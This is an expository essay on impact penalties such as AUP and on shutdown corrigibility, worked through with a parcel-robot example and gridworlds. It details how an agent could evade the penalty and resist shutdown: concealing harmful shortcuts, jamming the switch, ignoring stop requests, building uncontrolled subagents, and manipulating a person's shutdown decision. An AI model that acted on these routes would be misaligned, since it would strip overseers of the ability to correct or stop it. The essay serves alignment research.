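For a single task, this range contains some values as long as disabling the switch has any measured impact. The top of the range is 1 + p/(et) times the bottom. If one agent has many tasks, λ must be high enough to stop it from escaping for the most valuable task, but low enough that it will still do the least valuable one. If all the tasks have the same impact, a single λ works for all of them only when the largest V is less than 1 + p/(et) times the smallest.

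With p = 1 and t = 0.1, this limit is 201 at an error rate of 5% and 11 when a press is certain. The table applies these limits to three tasks.

| Value of the task | Lowest λ that secures waiting, e = 0.05 | Lowest λ that secures waiting, e = 1 | λ at which the agent gives up the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 9.1 | 100 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 91 | 1,000 |

At an error rate of 5%, any λ between 5 and 10 works for all three tasks. If the agent is certain of a press, a λ between 9.1 and 10 works for the first two. No λ works for all three, because a λ high enough to make the agent accept shutdown during the most valuable task would stop it from doing the least valuable one.

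The figure of 201 assumes a fixed penalty for disabling the switch. If the measured impact of disabling it instead shrinks in proportion to the chance of shutdown, as it roughly does in AUP, e cancels out and the limit is about 1 + p/t, which is still 11 at a 5% error rate. A factor of 11 is small for a general-purpose assistant, whose tasks might range from fixing a typing error to reorganising a company's accounts.

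The limit also depends on how much impact the tasks have. If an ordinary task changes as much as disabling the switch does (t = 1), the limit when a press is certain falls from 11 to 2. Lindner and colleagues explain that t may be large even for harmless work because many environments are chaotic. Small actions lead to large differences later, and an agent that predicts consequences in detail will attribute more of those differences to itself. A better world model could therefore narrow the range of λ that works. This probably affects a measure of attainable utility less than one that compares physical states of the world, since a change in the weather leaves most abilities unchanged.

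Tasks with high value and high impact are easier to accommodate than the table suggests. If impact rises in exact proportion to value, every task has the same upper limit on λ, and a λ just below that limit makes the agent wait whichever task it has. The penalty for a task's impact then cancels almost all of the task's value, so the agent has little to gain from escape. The dangerous case is a very valuable task with hardly any measured impact of its own.

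### Finding the weight

When Turner and colleagues tested a range of λ values in the Options gridworld with model-free AUP, side effects began to appear at small values. Given this result, they advise starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which would reduce the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough.

The designer starts with λ above V/t, where the agent does nothing, and lowers it until the agent begins the task. This is the safest point in the range, because it is at the top and the agent would start escaping only at the bottom. With p = 1, t = 0.1 and a task worth 1, the agent starts working when λ drops just below 10. At that weight, it would still accept a guaranteed shutdown during any task that has the same impact and is worth up to about 11.

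Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe the same procedure and doubt that it is safe. Because nobody knows the right weight in advance, the designer might lower it a million times while the agent does nothing, then skip the safe range in a single step and reach a dangerous weight. Lindner and colleagues add that with steps of a fixed size, this could happen every time.

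For the task worth 1, the workable penalty weights run from 0.91 to 10 when a press is certain. A designer who starts at 100 and subtracts 20 each time finds the agent idle at 20 and tries 0 next, which removes the penalty. A designer who halves the weight each time goes from 12.5 to 6.25, which is inside the range. Halving cannot skip a range whose top is at least twice its bottom, so this answers that part of the objection if the designer knows roughly how the impact of useful work compares with the impact of disabling the switch. If useful work has ten times as much impact as disabling the switch, the top of the range is only 1.1 times the bottom, and halving would usually miss it.

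Armstrong and Levinstein think a more serious problem is that there may be no safe range. People may notice what the AI does, report it and change their plans, which could affect economic policy or later AI development. If every useful action has a large impact, the agent must either do nothing or have a large impact. This objection applies most strongly to their own measures, which compare the whole world with one in which the AI was never switched on. In the off-switch calculation, disabling the switch adds to the impact of the task, so some safe range always exists, though it may be too narrow to find.

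As the designer lowers λ, she can see when the agent starts working, but she can't see how much further she could lower it before the agent would disable the switch, unless somebody tries to switch it off. That margin also applies only to tasks like the one she tested. Suppose she uses a minor task worth 1 and stops at a λ of 9. If the agent later takes on a task worth 100 and becomes certain that somebody will press the switch, it would gain about 90 points, net of the penalty, by disabling the switch, even though the penalty hasn't changed since the test.

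Impact penalties and similar corrections face three main hurdles, according to a commenter on *New paper*, the forum post in which Holtman announced his design for an agent that accepts correction. The penalty must not miss anything, the designer must work out how to trade it off against performance, and a model trained on the penalty must learn to behave according to it. The commenter, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (a paper on how trained models may acquire goals of their own), considers the last hurdle the hardest. The calculations above concern only the second hurdle and assume that the other two are solved.

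Lindner and colleagues suggest treating λ as a Lagrange multiplier, which in constrained optimisation is the weight at which a penalty would produce the same choice as a fixed limit. To rule out disabling the switch when it is certain to be pressed, a designer needs a λ of at least 0.91 if the task is worth 1, and at least 91 if it is worth 100. With a fixed λ, the agent will therefore disable the switch if the task is worth enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* addresses this by separating safety from the task with fixed gaps between their weights, after proving that no single reward can meet all five of the demands of Soares and colleagues in every environment of a broad class.

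Designers could also avoid estimating V by having the agent estimate it. *Corrigibility Transformation* asks the agent to predict the reward it would get if it could prevent an update to its goal without sacrificing anything, then uses that prediction to build a version of the goal that gives it no reason to prevent the update. In the off-switch calculation, this would amount to giving the agent a reward of V − k whenever somebody stops it. Waiting would then be worth V − k whatever the error rate, and even a tiny d would make it the better choice. The paper claims that its method sacrifices no performance, whereas a high λ clearly does. However, the method relies on honest predictions, since an agent that could inflate them would be rewarded too much for being stopped and might try to cause its own shutdown.

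### Bounding the task reward

A more direct remedy is to limit V. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend putting an upper bound on the task utility but not on the impact penalty, so that no gain can justify a very large impact. If no task can be worth more than 1 point in total, a flat penalty of 1 for disabling the switch is enough at every error rate, and the designer no longer needs to know how much the agent trusts people.

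If the parcel robot earns 1 point per parcel, a job of a thousand parcels is worth a thousand times as much as a job of one, far above the limit of 11 that applies when the press is certain. The designer could instead make n parcels worth n/(n + 10) points. One parcel is then worth 0.091 points, a thousand are worth 0.99, and no number of parcels is worth more than 1. The larger job is now worth only 10.9 times as much as the smaller one, so if both have an impact of 0.1, the robot will do either job and still accept shutdown when λ is just under 0.91.

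The bound has to apply to the total reward, because a cap of 1 point per step still allows a total of 250 when γ is 0.996. It also has to cover losses, because the agent's incentive depends on the difference in reward between staying on and being off. If a robot loses a point for every late parcel, and parcels keep arriving late after it is switched off, it can have a very large incentive to avoid shutdown even though its highest possible score is 1.

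Armstrong and Levinstein add that the agent should be able to get close to the upper bound fairly easily. An agent that has already earned 0.9 of a possible 1 point, and can't lose it, has at most 0.1 to gain by staying on. If the bound is very hard to approach, the agent always has most of the reward still to earn, so it has nearly as much reason to avoid shutdown late in the task as at the start.

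Bounding the reward makes the agent less ambitious. Suppose the impact of each delivery reduces the robot's score by 0.01 points. Under the original reward, the robot would keep delivering as long as there were parcels to deliver. Under the bounded reward, the 22nd parcel adds slightly more than 0.01 points and the 23rd slightly less, so the robot stops after 22. This may be fine for a courier with a fixed daily round, and the designer can choose a curve that flattens later. But if she wants the thousandth parcel to add nearly as much reward as the first, she has to let the total reward grow, and the penalty has to grow with it.

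A softer version sets no maximum but makes each further gain count for less. In a newsletter discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation, one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AIs describes this diminishing marginal utility and notes that it is compatible with maximising expected utility. If n parcels were worth the natural logarithm of n + 1, a thousand would be worth 6.9 points and a million 13.8. To cover stakes a thousand times as high, the designer would have to double the penalty rather than multiply it by a thousand, but she would still need some idea of the highest stakes the agent might meet.

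Bounding the reward is one of several ways to stop an agent from pushing its objective too far. *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* groups low-impact AIs with satisficers, which aim for a result that is good enough, because both set an absolute limit on optimisation, and it warns that both have problems. Unlike a satisficer, an agent with a bounded reward still prefers 0.99 to 0.98, and will take any action that gains the extra 0.01 if the penalty for that action is smaller than the gain.

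A designer who can't bound the reward could instead keep the agent away from tasks above a certain value. Thorstad requires an agent to accept shutdown only in a specified set of circumstances, and those circumstances could include such a ceiling. But the designer would need to know how much the agent values each task, and a trained agent's values may be quite different from the reward she wrote. If training has left it with an unbounded desire to deliver parcels, a bound in the written reward does not limit the penalty it would accept to stay on.

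## Losses of control that the penalty does not register

Raising the penalty weight λ helps only when the penalty measures some impact from the agent's escape. If people lose control but the value of acting, Qᵢ(s, a), still equals the value of doing nothing, Qᵢ(s, ∅), then PENALTY is zero at every λ.

### Ignoring a request

*Towards a New Impact Measure* treats shutdown as something that happens to the agent. Once the agent is off, it observes nothing more and scores zero on every goal. The essay's result about off-switches covers anything that would disable the agent, whether or not it was designed as a switch, but not cases where a supervisor asks the agent to stop and relies on it to comply.

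Suppose the parcel robot gets such a request. If it does nothing for a turn, it stays on and can attain 8 from auxiliary reward A and 4 from B. If it ignores the request and steps towards the door, it can also attain 8 and 4, so PENALTY is zero. If it complies by switching itself off, it can attain only 0.8 and 0.4, and AUP subtracts 0.60 from its reward. The penalty therefore discourages the robot from obeying.

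An auxiliary reward for obedience would not fix this. Suppose that C gives 1 point for every step that the robot is off after a request. Complying at once is worth 10. Doing nothing for a turn and then complying is worth 9, and so is stepping towards the door and then complying, so C adds no penalty for the step towards the door. Each Q-value is calculated as if the robot will start pursuing C on the next turn, so a robot that never complies always appears to be one turn away from complying. But the robot's ability to comply doesn't mean that humans can get it to, just as a thief who could easily return a stolen television may refuse when the owner asks. Turner made the general point in a comment on *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019).

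A designer could instead define ∅ as "carry out any outstanding request to stop, and otherwise do nothing". Complying would then incur no penalty, and stepping towards the door would incur a penalty of 6.0, the same as disabling the switch when shutdown is certain. But somebody would have to write a program that recognises genuine requests from people entitled to make them. Supervisors could also enforce their requests by cutting the power if the robot keeps working. AUP would then penalise the robot for blocking the power cut, but not for working until the power was cut.

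### Influence on the human's wish to press

If the supervisor is about to press the switch, AUP penalizes the robot as much for talking her out of it as for disabling the switch, because doing nothing would have led to shutdown. The penalty is much weaker when she doesn't want to press the switch because she doesn't know what the robot has done.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of shutdown if the robot does nothing, so it can attain 11.46 on average from the two auxiliary rewards. If it takes a harmful shortcut and the supervisor sees it, the chance of shutdown rises to 90%, the average falls to 2.28, and the AUP penalty is 0.54. If the robot hides the shortcut from her, the chance of shutdown stays at 5%, so Qᵢ(s, a) equals Qᵢ(s, ∅) and the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore gives the robot a 0.54-point incentive to hide what it does, and a larger λ increases that incentive.

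*Towards a New Impact Measure* describes this effect mainly as an advantage. If people promise to leave the agent on unless they see it misbehave, the agent has a strong incentive to act in ways they approve of, and it will do small harmful things only when it is practically sure that nobody will find out. This is reassuring while people can see most of what the agent does, but the threat of shutdown deters an agent much less if it is good at predicting what they will notice.

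The essay lists concealment among the known ways to game AUP and proposes a further test called intent verification. The test gives a prohibitive penalty to any action that doesn't make the agent's main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Turner expected every trick to include at least one such action, because a trick reduces the penalty without advancing the goal. Concealment that prevents a shutdown seems to be an exception. It makes the agent's goal more attainable, because an agent that stays on can deliver more parcels.

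### A no-op that is not inactive

In some environments, no action amounts to doing nothing. On the AXRP podcast, Turner gave the example of an agent that moves down a branching tree and must choose a branch at every step, closing off the others. He suggested that a good no-op leaves the agent able to pursue whatever goal people might want to give it later. He expected impact measures to have a lot of trouble where an agent must quickly make irreversible choices that depend on what people want.

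Where no default exists, Turner also suggested generating one by letting the default policy gain as much general ability as possible. In the gridworld with the crate, this default would correctly go around the crate. He said that nobody should use it with AUP in the real world, and the off switch example shows one reason. This default would disable the switch, so Qᵢ(s, ∅) would already include the escape. Disabling the switch would then incur no penalty, while waiting for the supervisor would. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, proposed a default that merely maintains the agent's present level of ability. That is milder, but a shutdown would remove nearly all of the agent's ability, so the agent would still have to resist shutdown to maintain that level.

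Even with a genuine no-op, the agent can change what happens after it. Suppose the parcel robot fits a device that jams the switch whenever a hand comes near. Doing nothing then no longer leads to shutdown. When the supervisor reaches for the switch, Qᵢ(s, ∅) is as high as if she had stayed away, so the robot incurs no penalty for standing still while the device stops her. AUP can penalize the robot only when it fits the device, and if shutdown is 5% likely at that point, the penalty is 0.032.

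### Why an agent may want to bind its later self

The jamming device also creates a conflict between what the robot wants now and what it will want later. If the task is worth 2 points, the robot would incur the small penalty for the device now to take the decision away from its later self, which would accept shutdown once the supervisor was at the switch.

Acting early incurs a smaller penalty because AUP recalculates SCALE, along with the baseline, at every step, and SCALE shrinks when the supervisor arrives. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proves that an agent's evaluation of a plan stays consistent over time, but only if the unit that scales the penalty stays constant. With a constant scale, the device and a later escape would incur the same penalty on average.

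Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences", found a conflict that a constant scale does not remove. He calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward to restrict its own later choices. Suppose a robot in a gridworld like his earns 1 point for reaching a blue button eight moves to the east. The only auxiliary reward is 1 point for reaching a red button three squares south of the route's midpoint. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, λ is 1, and the penalties are added up without scaling or discounting.

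The robot starts seven moves from the red button, so its attainable auxiliary reward is 0.9⁷, or 0.48. Halfway to the blue button, it is three moves from the red button and could attain 0.73. At the blue button, the attainable reward is 0.48 again. The penalties for the rise and the fall add up to 0.50, which is more than the 0.43 the blue button is worth after the delay, so the robot stays where it is.

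Suppose the robot now locks its steering, which takes no time, so that it cannot move south for 12 turns. The earliest it could reach the red button is then turn 15, which lowers its attainable auxiliary reward to 0.21 and incurs a penalty of 0.27. But walking to the blue button no longer changes when it could reach the red one, so the walk incurs no penalty. The robot was never going to move south, so locking its steering leaves it 0.16 better off overall.

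The stepwise baseline helps the robot reduce its penalty by locking its steering. Once the steering is locked, AUP compares each action with doing nothing in the locked state, so the robot is penalized for the lost ability only once. But Armstrong traced the incentive to the Q-values, which are calculated as if the agent will choose the best of its available actions. An agent can therefore change its measured ability by changing which actions are available, and it can benefit from this under other baselines too. Rewriting the model to include the lock in the state makes the agent formally consistent, but the agent would still put itself in the locked state.

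An agent can do the same thing more flexibly by handing the task to a successor. The first agent then stops acting, and with the stepwise baseline it incurs no penalty for its inaction, however long that lasts.

### The subagent objection

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) sets out Armstrong's full objection. A subagent is a machine that the agent builds to act on its behalf. In the main example, a robot has the parts for a second robot next to it. The first robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. AUP measures the first robot's impact by how soon it could reach a red button.

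The robot builds the subagent where it doesn't block the way to the red button, and programs it to do nothing for two turns and then pursue the robot's goals. If the robot headed straight for the red button, the subagent could neither help nor hinder it, so Qᵢ(s, a) equals Qᵢ(s, ∅) at every step of building the subagent. After activating the subagent, the robot does nothing. AUP then compares the no-op with itself, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does.

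This version relies on a comparison that looks one step ahead. If the comparison uses long rollouts of inaction, as Turner and colleagues' planning agents did, it includes what the subagent does while the first robot does nothing. Armstrong concludes that the subagent then faces roughly the same limits as under an inaction baseline. It has to keep the first robot's abilities near their baseline level but can freely increase its own.

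Armstrong illustrates the difference with two corridors. The first robot starts eight moves from the red button and incurs a penalty whenever it comes closer. With a high penalty weight, it takes a winding corridor and needs 28 turns to reach the blue button. A subagent can go straight there in nine, so the first robot gains by building one if construction takes fewer than 19 turns and has no other drawback. When the subagent passes the red button, it is one move away, which is worth 0.9 if γ is 0.9. The formula includes only the first robot's value, which is still 0.43 because that robot is eight moves away.

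This works only if the first robot gives up control of the subagent. If the robot could shout "go south" and the subagent obeyed, the robot would itself be able to reach the red button, and AUP would register that ability. The penalty thus favours subagents that don't take orders, and people who control the first robot cannot use it to stop such a subagent.

A subagent could become far more powerful than its builder. *Appendix*, an earlier post by Armstrong, illustrates this with a long corridor whose alcoves permanently give any robot the ability to teleport. The auxiliary reward is for reaching a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. With a large enough penalty, the robot zigzags along the corridor to stay always two moves from the nearest alcove. If it can build a subagent, the subagent enters an alcove and teleports to the goal while the builder does nothing. A commenter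 asked whether the reward had to be given for any robot being on the goal. Armstrong replied that if the builder itself had to be there, the subagent could disable the builder and carry it there.

The penalty can also miss a loss of control over shutdown in a simpler arrangement. Suppose the supervisor is at the parcel robot's switch, and the robot uses its last turn to activate a helper that will deliver the parcel. The robot is off at the end of the turn whether it activates the helper or does nothing, so it attains 0.8 from A and 0.4 from B either way, and PENALTY is zero. The supervisor has switched off the robot, but the delivery continues. The robot has an incentive to activate the helper only if its reward counts deliveries made after it is off. "Towards a New Impact Measure" sets utilities to zero after shutdown, which removes the incentive. Soares and colleagues ask for shutdown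 to cover any agents that the first agent builds, and AUP does not ensure this.

Armstrong finds that subagents let an agent become stronger than an impact penalty is meant to allow, but not weaker. If the robot has to give its own legs to the subagent, for example, it can no longer reach the red button, and a penalty on losses registers this unless the subagent still takes the robot's orders. Subagents therefore don't defeat relative reachability with an inaction baseline, but they mostly neutralise AUP. This is a problem for shutdown because AUP relies on penalising gains to discourage escape.

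One suggested fix was to choose auxiliary rewards that would change in value when the agent created a subagent. Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, answered that this requires a general definition of a subagent, and he suspects nobody can give one. He had already pointed out that even a rolling boulder could serve as the subagent. It makes no sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south, but a subagent with fixed programming is hard to distinguish from a boulder. He added that the penalty for creating the subagent would also have to exceed the penalties the agent would incur without the subagent. Turner, replying to *Appendix*, accepted that an agent could make its measured power stop matching its actual power, and called this the main open challenge in impact measurement.

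### Penalising gains in the agent's own goal

Turner's fullest reply was to measure the agent's ability to pursue its own task. Arbitrary auxiliary rewards leave a loophole, because an agent could build a machine that watches it and limits it whenever it starts to pursue one of them. Its measured abilities would stay level while it became much better at its task. An agent gains power in order to do better at its own goal, he argued, so the designer should use that goal as the auxiliary reward. It cannot become better at the task without becoming better at the task. *Towards a New Impact Measure* had already raised this possibility, and in 2020 Turner worked it out as the penalty

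λ · max(E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)).

V is the highest total task reward attainable from a state, s′ is the state after the action, and s″ is the state after doing nothing. The formula leaves out immediate reward, so the agent is not penalized for the reward it collects by doing useful work. It also does not penalize plans that make the agent less capable. The denominator is what the agent would lose by wasting a turn, and it keeps the penalty from shrinking when every change in ability is small.

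In the Correction gridworld, this agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, while the earlier version without rollouts did so at any λ up to 1. But the formula doesn't penalize escape specifically. If neither the action nor the no-op earns any immediate reward, the denominator for the agent's best action is always γ times the numerator, so the penalty is λ/γ whatever the action does. For the parcel robot, with 10 points for the parcel and γ at 0.9, the penalty is λ × 9/8.1 for disabling the switch and λ × 1/0.9 for the first step towards the door, both about 1.11λ.

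The agent may therefore have accepted shutdown in Correction because the goal was too far away. Each penalized step subtracts roughly λ, so when λ passes 0.125, a route with eight such steps loses more than the 1 point the goal provides. If that is the explanation, the agent would also refuse an equally long walk with no switch nearby.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion by asking how an agent could pursue a goal over time without becoming more able to achieve it. He expected the penalty to leave the agent either idle or simply maximising its reward, depending on λ. Turner thought there was a natural distinction between the two, since a factory manager can make a month's worth of paperclips without expanding the factory. Shah asked whether repairing machines, buying better steel or making people work longer hours would count as expansion, and Turner granted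 that these were good questions.

Victoria Krakovna objected that the variant loses the protection against side effects that random auxiliary rewards provide. Her example is an AI that earns reward for designing viruses in a laboratory. Reading biology textbooks makes the AI better at the task and incurs a penalty, but letting a virus escape might not incur one. Turner agreed that the variant was unsuitable for preventing ordinary accidents, but remained slightly more optimistic about it for superintelligent agents.

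Armstrong showed that the variant doesn't rule out subagents either. Suppose the agent needs N turns to build one. If it finishes on time, it programs the subagent to restrain the agent for one turn and then maximise the task reward. If it pauses for a turn and finishes late, it leaves out the restraint. The subagent starts maximising at the same moment in both cases, so on any given turn V is the same whether the agent builds or does nothing. The numerator is therefore zero throughout construction, and the penalty stays at zero afterwards because the agent does nothing. Turner basically agreed that an agent could undermine AUP if it could add arbitrary restrictions to its own future actions. The problem had survived his other improvements, which he took as some, though not strong, evidence that it was harder than the rest.

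### Formula or concept

Several of these failures depend on choices a designer could change. Including compliance in the no-op makes AUP penalize ignoring a request. A constant scale removes the reduction in the penalty for arranging an escape early, and long rollouts keep the penalty from disappearing as soon as the first agent stands still. Each change has its own drawbacks, but none requires a different concept of impact.

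Subagents and self-imposed restrictions are harder to deal with. In Armstrong's general statement of the problem, which doesn't mention subagents, an agent can evade a penalty defined by what it could do next by limiting what it could do next. In his extreme case, the agent is in a box inside a much more powerful machine. The machine is committed to obeying the agent in circumstances that will never arise, which keeps the agent's measured abilities exactly at the level the penalty requires. Changing the auxiliary rewards doesn't help, because an agent can adjust its own restrictions to suit whatever the designer measures. Under an inaction baseline, penalties on what actually happens in the world, rather than on any agent's abilities, do work against subagents. But they would register an escape from the off switch only through its effects, and a penalty on abilities was attractive because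 it could apply before the agent used its freedom.

Changing the penalty's formula would not solve the problem of concealment either. A supervisor who doesn't know about the harmful shortcut has lost her chance to object, but the robot can attain just as much as before. No set of auxiliary rewards for the robot would reliably detect this loss, because the difference is in what she knows.

On AXRP, Filan asked why AUP measures the robot's abilities, when a broken vase seems bad because people can no longer use it. Turner answered that it is hard to specify what actions a human has available, whereas the designer already knows the robot's. He added that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much people can lose. AUP measures whether the robot can still do the right thing, but not whether people can still correct it. In each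 of these cases, people's ability to correct the robot changes while the robot's measured abilities do not.

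## Penalising the loss of the human's ability to stop the agent

To catch hidden shortcuts and jammed switches, a designer could measure what people can still do and penalise the robot for reducing it. This takes more modelling than AUP because the designer has to specify which goals people might have and how they would act on each one.

### Non-obstruction

Turner proposed a standard of this kind in 2020 and called it non-obstruction. The standard covers a range of goals that people might have. For each goal g, V_g(on) is how well people would do by that goal with the agent running, and V_g(off) is how well they would do if they had never turned it on. Both values assume that people act as they would if g were their goal, including any mistakes they would make. The agent is non-obstructive if V_g(on) is at least V_g(off) for every goal in the range.

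Suppose the parcel robot's supervisor might want the parcel delivered, kept at the depot or returned to its sender. For each result, the table gives the chance that she gets it if she wants it. With the switch disabled, the robot delivers the parcel whatever she wants.

| What she wants | Robot off | Robot on, switch works | Robot on, switch disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
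| Parcel kept | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parcel returned | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a working switch, the robot is non-obstructive. It always sets out to deliver the parcel, but she can stop it if she wants something else. Once it disables the switch, it obstructs two of the three goals.

An agent that lets people correct it can still obstruct them, for example by acting too fast for anyone to stop it, while one that hides and does nothing may be impossible to correct but obstructs nobody. Turner values people's ability to correct an agent mainly because designers can't be sure in advance that it will leave people able to achieve their goals. He offers non-obstruction as a way of thinking about agents rather than as a design, since nobody can write down how people would act for every goal they might have.

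### Two acts that the measures score differently

Suppose the robot is certain that the supervisor wants the parcel delivered and won't press the switch. The robot would stay on whether or not it disabled the switch, so disabling it doesn't change the robot's attainable utilities, and the AUP penalty is zero. But disabling the switch reduces the supervisor's chance of keeping the parcel, if she wanted to, from 1 to zero, and her chance of returning it from 0.5 to zero.

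In the reverse case, suppose the robot knocks over empty boxes and loses as much of auxiliary reward B as in the earlier example of damage, so AUP again subtracts 0.15 points. None of the supervisor's three goals involves the boxes, so her abilities do not change. This result is correct if nobody needs the boxes, but measuring her abilities would also miss the damage if the boxes mattered for a goal the designer forgot to list.

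The first case matters more for shutdown. Under AUP, the robot could avoid shutdown with little penalty by acting while shutdown was still unlikely. A measure of what the human could do if she wanted something else doesn't shrink when the robot thinks she probably won't want it.

### Human power in bits

To turn this into a penalty, the designer needs to combine the goals into one number. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power as

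log₂ Σ_g C_g²,

where C_g is the person's chance of attaining goal g. (They allow exponents other than 2.) Squaring favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, is worth 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the same form from a list of axioms and discount goals that take longer to reach.

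Ignoring delays, the supervisor has log₂(0.25 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.58 bits with the robot off, 1.17 bits with it on and the switch working, and 0 bits once the robot disables the switch. Suppose the designer subtracts λ points for each bit the supervisor loses, compared with the robot doing nothing. If the task is worth 10 points and the robot assigns a 5% chance to shutdown, disabling the switch gains it an expected 0.5 points and removes 1.17 bits, so a λ of 0.43 is enough to stop it.

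When she reaches for the switch, the robot stands to gain all 10 points by disabling it. If the robot did nothing, she would now have 0.58 bits, so disabling the switch removes only 0.58 bits, and λ has to be at least 17 to deter it. Under the new measure, the robot no longer gets a smaller penalty for disabling the switch early, but a confident robot will still accept the penalty if the task is valuable enough.

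### Preserving power and maximising it

Heitzig and Potham use their measure of human power as the robot's objective rather than as a penalty. The robot has no task of its own and tries to increase human power over the long term, though it favours the best actions without always choosing them. It has a model of the world and of how people behave given each goal, but Heitzig and Potham assume that it forms no beliefs about which goals people actually have, so it can't become confident about what they want. In a small gridworld with no off switch, a robot trained this way fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved aside for a human whose destination it didn't know, in all five training runs.

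This robot responds to human error by asking for confirmation, whereas a confident robot in the off-switch game responds by bypassing people. Heitzig and Potham analyse a person who wants either A or B and orders the wrong one 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89 if the robot acts on a single order and 0.96 if it waits until she has confirmed the order once. Further confirmations lower the chance slightly, so the robot asks for one and then obeys.

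But maximising human power gives the robot a reason to resist shutdown, and that reason is stronger the more useful the robot is. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most values of the model's parameters, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. It also disables the pause button if it expects people to use the buttons too often, or if its help adds too much to their power.

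Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could instead use the measure as a constraint, such as forbidding any fall in human power. In the parcel example, that would forbid shutdown, which takes the supervisor from 1.17 bits to 0.58. To allow shutdown, the designer would have to set the minimum at the 0.58 bits she has with the robot off. But the robot could then make delivery and return certain while preventing her from keeping the parcel, because she would still have 1 bit. Non-obstruction rules this out because it considers each goal separately.

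Neither standard rules out a more helpful kind of escape. Suppose the robot disables its switch but does whatever the supervisor asks with the parcel. She can now attain each of the three goals for certain, which is worth 1.58 bits, and the robot obstructs none of them, but she can no longer turn it off. To make that loss count, the designer would have to add "the robot is off" to the list of goals. Even then, shutdown isn't guaranteed, because other gains could outweigh the loss. Heitzig and Potham include being able to destroy the robot among the human's goals, and their robot still usually disables the button.

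Other people's gains can also outweigh one person's loss, although their formula gives extra weight to people with little power. In the 2025 version, a person's last yes-or-no choice is worth 1 bit. No gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit can justify taking that choice away, but gains to two people can if each goes from 1 bit to more than 2. A robot could therefore take the switch from a supervisor who had no other power in order to give two of her colleagues that much more power.

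### Measuring how far people can change the agent

Turner has also suggested a more direct measure, the largest possible mutual information between what people do now and the agent's policy at some later time. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and mutual information is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If the supervisor can install any of three policies, the measure is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If she can only stop the robot or let it continue, it is 1 bit. If the robot has disabled the switch and all other means of correction, it is 0.

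The designer doesn't need a list of goals, but has to model which actions people might think to take and how each would change the agent's policy. The measure uses whichever probabilities for people's behaviour give the highest result. Disabling the switch would therefore still lower the measure by a full bit, even if the robot is certain the supervisor will never press it.

Turner warns against letting a capable AI optimise this measure. It counts how many ways people can change the agent, but not whether the changes are the ones they asked for, so an agent that did the opposite of every instruction could score just as highly. An agent could also kill a person just before adopting the policy she had requested. The measure includes trivial settings too, so if the robot added ten yes-or-no settings that made no practical difference and disabled its off switch, it would add 10 bits to its score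 and remove 1.

### When a working switch is not enough

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that may manipulate a person before she decides whether to shut it down. She is equally likely to value further conversation at 1 or at −1, and shutdown is worth 0. If the chatbot leaves her alone and obeys, the result is worth 0.5 on average. If it manipulates her into requesting the opposite of what would be good for her and then obeys, the switch still works, but the chatbot stops when she would have enjoyed the conversation and continues when she wouldn't. The result is then worth −0.5 on average.

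Carey and Everitt define three conditions for control over shutdown:

- *Obedience*: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and any subagents shut down with probability 1.
- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever, given the information she has, letting the agent continue is worse on average than shutting it down.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down would leave the human no worse off, on average, than some neutral level, which they set at 0.

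An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets the first and third conditions and ensures that the human is vigilant. Such an agent provably leaves the human at or above the neutral level on average.

The vigilance condition covers the hidden shortcut, which AUP didn't penalise. Under this condition, the value of continuing depends on what the robot actually does, even if the supervisor doesn't know about it. If the robot secretly takes harmful shortcuts often enough to make continuing worse than shutdown, the supervisor is vigilant only if she stops it despite seeing nothing wrong. The robot can't rely on her to do that, so it has to inform her or stop taking the shortcuts. With more information, she can also remain vigilant while stopping the robot less often.

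Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the robot rewires a warehouse so that letting it continue loses 20 points and shutting it down loses 100. A vigilant supervisor would leave it on, and the robot could be obedient because she would never ask it to stop. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to their version of non-obstruction, as long as the changes considered in people's goals and behaviour don't undermine vigilance. The robot passes their version, which compares continuing with shutting down now, but fails Turner's original test, which compares its effects with never having turned it on.

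A confident agent may be able to serve people's wishes without giving them control, because it doesn't need their requests to know when to shut down. In the chatbot example, it could manipulate the person into making the wrong request and then do the opposite, which again gives 0.5. It would shut down exactly when that is best for her. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, it would do the opposite of what she wanted every time. Carey and Everitt prove that, under some further conditions, an agent that is uncertain about her values must keep her vigilant and obey the requests she actually makes in order to shut down reliably when it should.

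They propose an algorithm that maximises reward only among policies that meet all three conditions, so no reward is high enough to justify breaking one. They also suggest that AUP could help with caution, because it favours actions whose effects are small or reversible. Used this way, an impact penalty makes shutdown safer, but another part of the design has to make the agent obey.

### Is the ability to stop an agent any easier to define?

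The most serious objection is that this replaces one undefined idea with another. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function. If designers could write that function down, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for an off switch. People need the switch most when the designers have got that function wrong.

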